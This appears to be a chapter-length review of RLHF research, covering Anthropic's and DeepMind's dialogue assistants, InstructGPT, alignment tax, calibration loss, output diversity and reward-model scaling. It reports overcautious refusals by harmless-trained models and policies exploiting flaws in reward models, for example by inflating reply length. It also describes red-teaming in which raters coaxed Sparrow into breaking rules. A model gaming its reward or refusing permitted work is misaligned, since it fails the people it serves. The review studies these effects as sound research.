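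Some of this tension came from how Anthropic collected its data. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply at each turn, so the conversations got worse as they went on, and beyond the first turn the dataset contained few examples of a harmful request handled well. The reward model could learn what to avoid but not what a good response looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains why it won't help and perhaps talks the user out of the plan, a skill they informally called hostage negotiation. Such a reply might satisfy both groups of raters. Anthropic partly corrected the overcaution by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future red-teaming.

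In its other main experiment, Anthropic collected fresh data to keep its reward models accurate as the replies improved. For about five weeks, crowdworkers compared replies from its latest policies, and roughly once a week the company trained new reward models and policies on the fresh comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to those trained on the older data. But the newer policies had also learned from about 20% more data, with better training settings.

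Bai and colleagues removed both differences in a controlled test, for helpfulness only. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies. They trained a second with the same settings and the same total number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of three sources: the original model, a best-of-N system (usually with N at 16), and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so comparisons of better replies were more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original ones. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the weekly retraining, because a third of the second dataset came from best-of-N sampling. The researchers also acknowledge that the crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which alone may have made later comparisons better.

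Even with fresh data, crowdworkers' preference for the policy rose less during reinforcement learning than the reward model predicted, so the model's scores could not replace human judgments. Anthropic's KL penalty did little to restrain the policy. Its coefficient, β, was 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed under 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point. The researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

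Anthropic also compared its best policy with human writers. It hired writers with good records on a freelance site to compose nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. For each conversation, it removed the assistant's final reply, had the policy generate 17 replacements, and took the one that the reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred the policy's reply to the writer's about 57% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of 0.28. The gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was 1.7, since raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

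Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not represent performance on real tasks, and that nobody was trying to make the model fail. They also found it somewhat inconsistent with their other rankings. Another reason for caution is that the judges were Anthropic's own crowdworkers. The policy had been trained to produce what such people choose, while the writers had seen only a few examples. If crowdworkers like a confident reply with a dead link, the policy, unlike the writers, has had a chance to learn this.

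### Sparrow

DeepMind tried to make the raters' job more specific. Sparrow was meant to answer factual questions in conversation, and it could search Google and show the rater a passage of up to 500 characters as evidence. Raters chose the best of several replies, as in the other studies. In a separate task, DeepMind gave each rater one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" or a ban on pretending to have a body, and asked them to talk Sparrow into breaking it. The raters then recorded whether Sparrow had broken the rule.

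From the second task DeepMind trained a rule model, which reads a conversation and a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke it. The reward in reinforcement learning was then

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

with the first two terms rescaled to a common range. (DeepMind averaged over all the rules, with a higher rule score for a reply more likely to comply.) The finished system also used best-of-N sampling, with the preference and rule models together choosing among eight replies, four with search results and four without.

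Raters agreed with each other more when they judged replies against specific rules. In an experiment with 1,078 conversations, Glaese and colleagues compared judgements on specific rules with judgements on a single general rule against harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.53 on whether a reply had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule.

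In the main test, raters chose among Sparrow's reply and those of two versions of prompted Chinchilla, one that always searched and one that never did. They preferred Sparrow more often than any other version DeepMind tested this way. When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind's own summary, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the original prompted model broke rules about three times as often. The rule-breaking test covered 18 of the 23 rules, and raters judged their own attempts.

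When raters thought a turn needed a factual answer and Sparrow replied with evidence, they judged the reply both plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. This is the figure most often used to represent Sparrow's accuracy. DeepMind reported the same measure for other versions, and those results show that little of the figure depends on reinforcement learning.

| Version | Plausible and supported | Showed evidence when raters thought it necessary |
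|---|---|---|
| Prompted, one reply | 70% | 70% |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 71% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned, one reply | 57% | 84% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 8 | 76% | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% | 87% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 (Sparrow) | 78% | 84% |

When the reward models chose among eight replies, the prompted model reached 71% and the fine-tuned model reached 76%. Without that selection, the fine-tuned model did worse than the prompted one. Reinforcement learning added two points to the 76%, but this may not be a real improvement, because raters judged 220 of Sparrow's replies on this measure, which gives a standard error of nearly three points.

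The right-hand column further weakens the case for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the two columns shows that Sparrow gave a plausible, supported reply on about 66% of the turns that called for evidence, and the fine-tuned model with the same selection did so on about 69%. But Sparrow was sometimes justified in omitting evidence. It sometimes declined medical questions, as its rules required, and in about half the cases where it gave no evidence, raters changed their minds after reading the reply and agreed that none was needed.

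Reinforcement learning did better on the other measures. The version that combined it with selection among eight replies had the best results for both raters' preferences and resistance to rule-breaking.

Evidence can support a false claim, so some of Glaese and colleagues also checked the models' claims against outside sources. They used 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with prompted Chinchilla, in which raters had asked factual questions without trying to trick the system. They report that 82% of Sparrow's rated replies were true or mostly true, compared with 63% of prompted Chinchilla's. Counting only replies rated simply true, the figures were 63% for Sparrow and 44% for prompted Chinchilla.

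This is the closest any of the three studies came to testing conversational answers against the facts, and the result is encouraging. But Sparrow could search the web and the prompted model in this test could not, and a model that can look up answers should be right more often whether or not it has been trained on preferences. The people who checked the answers had also built the system. Glaese and colleagues call the exercise small and coarse, and say that it isn't hard to find errors if one looks for them.

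Another of their tests distinguishes more clearly between the answers raters preferred and the answers that were supported by evidence. They compared a version of Sparrow that always searched with GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quotations. Raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, but judged only 54% of them plausible and supported, compared with 59% of GopherCite's. With 121 questions, the five-point difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the preferred answers were better supported.

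### What happens when preference is the only reward

DeepMind also trained several policies with parts of the method removed. It started each one from Chinchilla and turned off web search and best-of-N selection. Training with the preference score as the only reward led raters to prefer the policy's replies to prompted Chinchilla's much more often, but they also succeeded more often in getting it to break the rules.

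DeepMind made two changes to training, and each reduced rule violations. It added hostile conversations, some written by people and some generated by another language model, and it included the rule model's score in the reward. The policy trained with both changes broke the fewest rules, and raters still substantially preferred it to prompted Chinchilla.

Glaese and colleagues note that this agrees with Anthropic's finding. The agreement carries some weight because the two companies used different models, raters and definitions of harm. Together the studies establish that training a model for one kind of approval can make it worse by another, and that training for both reverses much of the decline. They do not establish a fixed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, because better data might have reduced the conflict in both cases. Anthropic's raters had been steering conversations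 towards harm, and many of DeepMind's preference raters had never done the rule task, so they may have chosen rule-breaking replies without realising it.

Even with both remedies, Sparrow was no better than the baselines on five rules: those against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest that search may be part of the reason, because the web offers convincing support for medical claims and even for stereotypes. They had also collected less data on these rules to protect the raters from distressing material. The lack of data explains some of the results better than others. DeepMind had only 546 ratings for the rule on stereotypes, compared with 4,302 for the one against claiming feelings or opinions. But it had 1,168 for medical advice, more than the 1,013 for financial advice, which is not among the five.

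Rules of this kind also apply to one conversation at a time, and some faults are visible only across many. DeepMind tested for one such fault, stereotyping, with questions about people from different social groups. The text given with each question does not contain the answer, so the correct reply is "I don't know". On a scale where 0 means no overall lean and 1 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer, the average score rose from 0.05 for the prompted model to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. It rose in 10 of the 11 question categories, with larger effects for age, disability and physical appearance. Much of the increase seems to have come from the model answering "I don't know" less often. A rater who saw only one of these answers might find it harmless.

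### How far the results confirm one another

All three studies found that raters preferred the trained model to the version it was trained from. This finding about what raters choose is solid, because three companies obtained it in one year with different models and separate groups of raters, and OpenAI obtained it again with people who had no part in the training. The size of the gain is much less certain, since OpenAI's 85% is a win rate against a model that often did not answer the question.

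Anthropic used its method again later in 2022 for *Constitutional AI*, a paper mainly about replacing some of the human judgements with a model's. The company trained helpful assistants by the same process and, for comparison, trained new helpful-and-harmless ones on human feedback. It restated its earlier findings that RLHF significantly improved instruction-following and that training on both datasets made the assistant significantly more harmless. Anthropic still relied on the method, but restating its own findings did not independently replicate them.

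More than one of these studies found that raters generally preferred the trained models and that helpfulness conflicted with harmlessness. All of that evidence dates from 2022 and comes from the companies that built the systems. Anthropic's controlled test of fresh data, its 57% result against hired writers, and DeepMind's figures for factual accuracy each rest on a single study. None of these results show what the same training would add to the stronger starting models of 2025 and 2026.

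The studies also share a limitation that more raters would not remove. Each rewarded the policy for one reply at a time. Anthropic's policy continued conversations that crowdworkers had already held, but only by a single reply. If a user asks which laptop to buy, a question about their budget might lead to much better advice two turns later. But the reward model has to score the question as it stands, beside a reply that recommends a laptop immediately. It can score the question highly only if raters had valued such questions when they saw them.

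DeepMind's training of Sparrow partly addressed longer conversations. Sparrow generated both the user's and the assistant's turns, and each acceptable reply was added to the context for the next, up to twelve turns. The rule model also took the whole conversation as input. But each turn was rewarded separately, and a reply got no credit for its effect on later turns.

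## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

In 2022, raters mostly judged replies to the same kinds of request that developers had used in training. But preference training changes the parameters a model uses for every task, so it can affect how well the model translates, does arithmetic or answers multiple-choice exams, even if raters saw no examples of these. Researchers call a loss on other tasks an alignment tax. To measure it, they run benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) before and after the training. After one round of training, scores often rise on some benchmarks, fall on others and stay level on the rest.

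The measured gain can also depend on the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt starts with a few example questions and answers that show the task and the expected format. If training improves only the zero-shot score, it may have taught the model no more than those examples would have.

### Losses and gains in the 2022 models

Bai and colleagues tested their models on seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion. After RLHF, the small models lost a lot of accuracy, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy zero-shot and stayed about level few-shot. On TriviaQA, however, the training did not help even the large models.

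Bai and colleagues warn that experimenting only on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. But their test may have exaggerated the difference between small and large models. Crowdworkers had compared replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited models of that size. The multiple-choice prompts also listed the options explicitly, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

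OpenAI found performance losses in a much larger model. The table gives scores for its 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included examples. The last column shows the finished InstructGPT.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: answers both true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
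| RTE: whether a passage supports a conclusion | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST: sentiment of short texts | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| HellaSwag: most plausible next event | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: reading with arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

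The columns separate the stages only roughly, because reinforcement learning started from a slightly different fine-tuned model that had also been trained on some pretraining text. Still, the stages clearly had different effects. Nearly all of the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and most of the loss on SQuADv2 came during training against the reward model. Translation got worse at both stages, and sentiment classification hardly changed.

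Model size cannot be the whole explanation for the alignment tax. Both companies tested their models on HellaSwag. Preference training raised the zero-shot score of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, but OpenAI's larger model fell from 78.1% to 74.3% before the company added pretraining text. Most of that drop came during supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate written answers and left its score at 75.3%. Anthropic had no such stage. The two companies also scored multiple-choice questions differently, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

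To counter these losses in performance, OpenAI computed two updates for each batch, one from the reward and one from next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining data, using eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes. This reduced the drop in scores on every benchmark where scores had fallen, with little effect on which replies labellers preferred. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. When OpenAI raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's penalty coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell considerably.

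A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the policy's replies to the training prompts, not to material such as French newspapers or census data, which pretraining text covers directly. The remedy also had limits. When OpenAI trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

Some of the measured alignment tax may come from answer format. One DROP passage gives the age distribution of a city and asks which age group had the second most people. The reference answer is "25 to 44", and the score (F1) rewards words shared with that answer and penalises extra ones. A model that replies "The age group 25 to 44 had the second most people" is right, but by a simple word count it scores about 0.43 out of 1. InstructGPT's DROP results fit this explanation. Its zero-shot score was 15.2, compared with GPT-3's 27.5, but with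 examples of short answers in the prompt it came within two points of GPT-3. Format can't explain the whole gap, because the version fine-tuned without added pretraining text scored more than seven points below GPT-3 even with the examples.

### Code and summaries

Bai and colleagues also tested whether preference training interferes with a specialised skill. They applied the usual RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness to models that Anthropic had fine-tuned on Python code. The crowdworkers' comparisons included almost no code. The researchers then tested the models on HumanEval, in which a model completes a Python function from its description and automated tests check the result. Again, the smaller models got worse and the larger ones improved.

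RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied, which could raise its success on a single attempt while making further attempts less useful. To test this, the researchers measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. They tried ten sampling settings for each of the two 52-billion-parameter models and kept the best for each k, so that a poor setting wouldn't put either model at a disadvantage. The RLHF model did better at every value of k, up to 100.

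This is good evidence that RLHF doesn't make models worse at coding, at least large ones. It is weaker evidence that RLHF taught the model to program, since the code model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes models write worse code.

The researchers trained a reward model on a mixture of their own comparisons and the comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had collected in 2020. It predicted raters' choices on each kind of data as accurately as a reward model trained on that kind alone, which shows that one reward model can learn both tasks. The researchers did not report training a policy on the mixture, so the result does not show that the assistant's summaries would stay as good.

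### GPT-4 before and after

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compared the pretrained model with the finished one on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the training does not substantially change the model's capability.

The average hides large changes in both directions. Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell. AP Chemistry went from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics from 90.0% to 76.7%. These two changes are weak evidence that RLHF helps with chemistry and harms economics, because the microeconomics exam has only 30 questions and the drop amounts to four of them. The longest exam, a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, gives a more precise estimate, and its score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, that drop is a little under two standard errors,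 so there may be a small real loss, but nothing in the table suggests a large one.

OpenAI ran this comparison with worked examples in the prompt. It did not compare the models on essays and other free-response questions, because the finished model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an advantage. The exam result therefore applies to questions where the examples already show the pretrained model what to do.

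On TruthfulQA, the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but RLHF improved its score greatly, even compared with few-shot prompting. This agrees with InstructGPT's result, although OpenAI did not check whether GPT-4's RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

### Less variety and worse calibration

A model can keep its accuracy but become less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer 70% probability. The pretrained GPT-4 was very close to this on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark spanning 57 subjects, but OpenAI found that post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

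The e^(r/β) factor in the formula for the best policy shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and that these figures are accurate. If the reward model scores A 0.2 higher than B, perhaps for its wording, and β is 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of about 7.4. The policy now gives A a probability of about 95%, but A is still right only 70% of the time.

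Users cannot see token probabilities in a chat, but a model can also state its confidence in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared the two for several models trained with human feedback. For GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the token probabilities. For GPT-4, they were still better after temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor. RLHF had therefore not removed the models' information about their own uncertainty. Asking a trained model for its confidence is a better way to get that information than reading its token probabilities, which are no longer a good guide.

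The same calculation explains why responses become less varied. If a model is equally likely to begin a story in two ways and raters slightly prefer one, a score gap of 0.2 changes the 50–50 split to 88–12. Bai and colleagues encountered this when they tried to measure gender bias. After RLHF, their models were more than ten times less likely to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. The few remaining cases were mostly noise, so the researchers had to rewrite the test. With the new wording, the biases of the large RLHF models closely resembled those of ordinary language models sampled at a lower temperature, a setting that makes likely words even more likely.

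*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-N on how well they handled inputs unlike the training data and how much their outputs varied. RLHF carried over to new inputs better than supervised fine-tuning, but it produced less varied text. A model trained with RLHF may therefore handle an unfamiliar request better but give more similar answers when a user asks for ten ideas.

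Lambert also thinks that RLHF generalises far better than instruction fine-tuning. His intuition is that the model learns what makes one whole reply better than another, rather than the exact tokens of a single answer.

Preference training may not account for all the lost variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on different data. A third, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. Across 13 models, 15 tasks and four measures of diversity, the same training method had different effects depending on the data used in earlier stages. The loss persisted whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so it came from the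 trained parameters rather than the output format.

Developers can also train for variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a novelty bonus to the usual reward and tested it on models with one to seven billion parameters. The outputs became more varied, and GPT-4 gave the new policies higher scores than plain RLHF on MT-Bench, a set of general questions outside the training data. GPT-4's head-to-head verdicts are harder to interpret because the new policies won only 22% to 33% of comparisons, which is an advantage only if most of the others were ties. Still, the added variety did not visibly reduce quality in these small models.

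### What later developers leave to verifiable rewards

Current post-training has more stages than InstructGPT's did. In Lambert's account, supervised fine-tuning teaches the format of an answer, and preference training mainly adjusts style, with a smaller gain in capability. Training with verifiable rewards then raises performance in subjects where answers can be checked. This is a practitioner's summary, and the effects of the stages can overlap. For example, InstructGPT's 42-point gain on TruthfulQA after fine-tuning is more than a change of style.

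*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a family of Nvidia reasoning models whose training closely follows this division of labour. The developers ran RLHF first, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and on code. They removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts because a reward model may score such answers less reliably than a checker. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered the score on AIME25, a set of competition problems from 2025, by 2%.

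The loss is small, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the exact figure is unreliable. But a decline is plausible, because a reward model that cannot follow a proof has to score it on features such as clarity and confidence, and reinforcement learning will improve those features whether or not the answer is right. The developers also found that training often became unstable or collapsed when the RLHF stage used prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, though larger reward models handled such prompts better.

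The table below shows what these results imply for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Effect seen at the preference stage | Role of verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | Large gains for InstructGPT and GPT-4 | None in those models' reported tests |
| Multiple-choice exams | Level on average for GPT-4 | Not part of the comparison |
| Reading comprehension and translation | Losses for InstructGPT, mostly reversed by pretraining text | Not part of the comparison |
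| Python functions | Modest gain for Anthropic's large models, no better than a good prompt | Code has its own later stage in *Nemotron-Cascade* |
| Competition mathematics | Small loss in *Nemotron-Cascade* when RLHF included such prompts | Main source of reward |

The last two rows do not rule out that preference training could improve mathematics or code. Nvidia's developers excluded those subjects from the RLHF stage, so it could not show gains in them. They had little reason to include them, because automatic checks were available and more reliable than preference judgments.

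### Other languages

Because InstructGPT's training data was almost all in English, its behaviour in other languages tests whether the gains carry over. When asked in French for a story about a frog, it wrote one in French. When the same request was in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English and left the Swedish word for frog, "groda", untranslated. GPT-3 responded to the Swedish prompt with more writing prompts in Swedish.

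The model's ability to carry out requests carried over to other languages, but its tendency to answer in the user's language carried over only partly. OpenAI repeatedly saw the model answer in the wrong language but did not count how often this happened, and it had picked these prompts to show the model following instructions. The comparisons did include some requests in other languages, and labellers sometimes used a translation service to judge simple ones in languages they didn't speak.

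OpenAI translated MMLU into a range of languages, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, and in most of them GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 had in English. Because this compares two different models, it does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of RLHF. It does suggest that a strong model's knowledge is available in many languages. If so, preference training in English would not have to supply that knowledge, only teach a way of answering that the model then uses in other languages.

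### From single replies to whole conversations

Bai and colleagues rewarded their model for one reply at a time. They planned to train on several turns, and noted that this would require another model to write the user's messages.

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, trained agents on whole conversations for two tasks: supporting people with mental health problems and persuading people to donate to charity. They started with a fixed collection of dialogues, each with a reward for how it ended. A language model processed a finished dialogue and suggested better replies the agent could have given at various points. This is easier than planning ahead because the finished dialogue includes the person's reactions. A second model, fine-tuned on the original dialogues, generated a possible continuation of the conversation,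 and a language model scored the new ending.

When Hong and colleagues prompted language models to play the person, many gave responses that were too agreeable and too formal, which would have made every strategy look successful, so they trained a simulator on real responses instead. They also trained a "hard" simulator on the least successful quarter of the dialogues, to represent people who resist.

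From the combined data, the researchers estimated Q, the reward that a given move eventually leads to, and V, the value of the best move available. The policy is then

π(move) ∝ π₀(move) × e^(α(Q − V))

where π₀ is a language model fine-tuned on the dialogues and α sets how strongly the estimates count. This has the same form as the best policy in ordinary RLHF, with the expected outcome of the conversation in place of the score for one reply. Suppose an assistant can ask about a user's budget or recommend a laptop at once, and that the conversation ends well 80% of the time after the question and 50% of the time after the recommendation. With α at 5, the policy raises the odds of asking the question by a factor of about 4.5. (The actual method does this for each token.) The question now gets credit for what follows it.

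Hong and colleagues report that their agents greatly outperformed existing ones in a study with real users. This is evidence that training on outcomes can improve a conversation in ways that prompting or imitation did not. Hong and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training has so far been less effective in long conversations, and their result is not evidence that it carries over to them. They also trained a separate agent for each task, with a reward suited to that task. A general assistant has no single measure of a good ending, and even an outcome that is easy to measure, such as a donation, may be better for the charity than for the person talking.

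### Whether preference training adds new ability

Many of these results are compatible with the sceptical view that preference training only brings out what a model learned in pretraining. For example, Lambert asked the pretrained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model already had the fact and named George W. Bush, but then went on to an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

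Telling the two possibilities apart requires testing the pretrained model with good prompts and many attempts. If a good prompt or a few examples bring it up to the trained model's level, training has made an existing ability easier to use. The same is true if the pretrained model succeeds in two attempts out of a hundred and the trained model in sixty. If the trained model succeeds where the pretrained model fails under every reasonable prompt, however many attempts it gets, training has probably added a new ability.

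By this standard, most of the evidence favours the sceptics. Anthropic's large models improved on zero-shot but not few-shot evaluations, and a prompt with code examples raised HumanEval scores slightly more than RLHF did. RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's exam average, and OpenAI used the pretrained GPT-4 for its published academic benchmark scores, including 86.4% on MMLU. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations of InstructGPT's skill with code, GPT-3 also answered the question about half the time.

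The TruthfulQA result is the hardest for sceptics to explain. Even with six example questions and answers in the prompt, GPT-3 gave a true and informative answer only 25% of the time, compared with 69% for InstructGPT. But the score depends on the prompt. When OpenAI added an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT's score fell to 32% because it declined to answer far more often. And a model that repeats a popular misconception may still have the correct fact in its parameters, so the training could have changed which of the two it produces.

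The mathematics also gives a reason to expect this pattern. The best policy under the RLHF objective only reweights replies that the starting model could already produce. In theory, this reweighting can turn a reply the model would almost never write into its usual answer, since with β at 0.1, a score advantage of two points multiplies a reply's odds by nearly 500 million. In practice, however, the policy learns from the replies it samples. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 256,000 replies to 31,000 prompts, or about eight per prompt. Improvement on one prompt can help with others, but a solution that the model finds once in a million attempts would probably never have been rewarded.

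## Whether the gains grow with models, data and compute

In pretraining, a language model's error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text and computation, so they can forecast the result of a large run from several small ones. If preference training worked the same way, developers could increase the gains of 2022 by scaling it up. They can use a larger policy, a larger reward model, more comparisons or more optimisation, and the evidence differs for each. A larger reward model has usually helped, but longer optimisation has stopped helping fairly early.

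### Larger policies

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied nearly all of these in one set of experiments, training more than twenty GLM models with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. To test the effect of policy size, they kept the reward model and the training recipe fixed. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from reinforcement learning fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gains also shrank as the policy grew with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so a reward model smaller than its policy cannot be the whole explanation.

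These averages cover MATH (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (difficult science questions). In one run with the 9-billion-parameter policy, the average rose from 32.3 to 36.8, a gain of 4.5 points. The gain drops to 2.8 points if the average also includes MMLU, where the score fell by a point, and GSM8K, a set of simpler mathematics problems where it rose by about a point.

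A smaller gain also does not necessarily mean a weaker method, because larger policies start with higher scores and have fewer errors left to correct. The 9-billion-parameter policy's gain removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter policy's gain of 1.9 points would have removed the same share if that policy had started at about 71%. If it started lower, it benefited less by this measure too.

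A bigger difficulty is that the reward model was not trained only on preferences. Hou and colleagues trained it on comparisons for chat, but on labels of correct or incorrect for mathematics and code, which made up about 60% of the data. Its scores on those subjects were therefore estimates of correctness, and the shrinking gain shows how well a policy learns from such estimates. Developers have since moved much of the training on mathematics and code to verifiable rewards. The comparison of policy sizes included no chat benchmark, so it does not show whether larger policies gain less in the conversations for which developers still rely on preferences.

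Bai and colleagues had tested a similar question with human raters in 2022. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their replies, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores. On this scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 64%, however strong the two models are. Plotted against model size, the scores of the starting models and the RLHF models formed roughly parallel lines, which means crowdworkers preferred the trained model to its own starting point by a similar margin across the sizes tested, up to 52 billion parameters.

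The two results do not contradict each other. The studies used different tasks and mostly different model sizes, and a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, whereas Elo scores have no maximum. Anthropic's comparisons suited the larger models best, so the parallel lines may overstate the larger models' relative gains. The small models might have gained more from comparisons of their own replies, and the lines would then have converged as size increased.

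Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tested whether an improvement to RLHF also works on a larger model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they changed which prompts they used and the order in which they used them. On the harder of their two test sets, this raised the overall score by 1.2 points for a model of about 25 billion parameters and by 1.4 points for one of about 150 billion, so the benefit held at the larger size. Because they measured this gain against ordinary RLHF, the result does not show whether RLHF itself improves larger models more or less than smaller ones.

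A larger policy may also exploit flaws in its reward model sooner. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. The rewards came from language-model judges that chose the better of two stories, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model rated the results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing before choosing, the largest policy reached the highest peak rating, but its ratings declined after about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies exploit a judge's weaknesses earlier, though they did not test this.

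When the judge gave only a verdict, without written reasoning, larger policies earned higher ratings. The ratings include any advantage these policies had before training, so they don't show that larger policies gained more from it.

### Larger reward models

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. Accuracy in predicting crowdworkers' choices rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each fourfold increase added a similar number of percentage points. The trend was less regular on some kinds of data, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries.

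Larger reward models were also harder to exploit. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one. The split-data test probably understates exploitation, since two reward models trained on the same crowdworkers' choices may share some errors.

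A more accurate reward model should produce a better policy, and in Hou and colleagues' experiments it usually did for reasoning. They trained the 9-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, with four sampled replies per prompt. The average over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 before reinforcement learning to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger one. Both gains were far smaller than those from using the same reward models for best-of-N selection. The reward model could often pick out a good answer among several, but the policy learned only part of what it needed to produce one on its first attempt.

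On AlignBench, which tests how well a model handles requests in Chinese, the order was reversed, and the smaller reward model had a clear advantage. Hou and colleagues left out the benchmark's reasoning questions to concentrate on general preferences. They suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the comparisons, which is plausible given how often raters disagree, but they did not test this. The AlignBench result is the only chat result in the study, and it comes from just two reward models.

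In *Nemotron-Cascade*, however, a larger reward model improved results on chat. Nvidia trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest produced the best scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of demanding chat requests, after adjustment for style. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward partly by writing longer replies, while reply length stayed much more stable with the largest. The largest also gave about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on the AIME25 math test, or roughly one problem. On code, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%.

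Part of the disagreement may come from what the reward model has to predict. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The answer with more net votes in each pair counted as the preferred one. They measured the loss on twelve test sets of three kinds.

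Some of the test sets contained replies with planted mistakes, or well-written replies that missed the question. Loss on these fell steadily with more data for models of all sizes. On others, the reward model had to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of these, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some but got worse on others. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The remaining test sets recorded preferences: votes by users of Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare two anonymous models), and judgements by trained annotators and by GPT-4. On these, more data did not reduce the loss at any model size, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models differed little.

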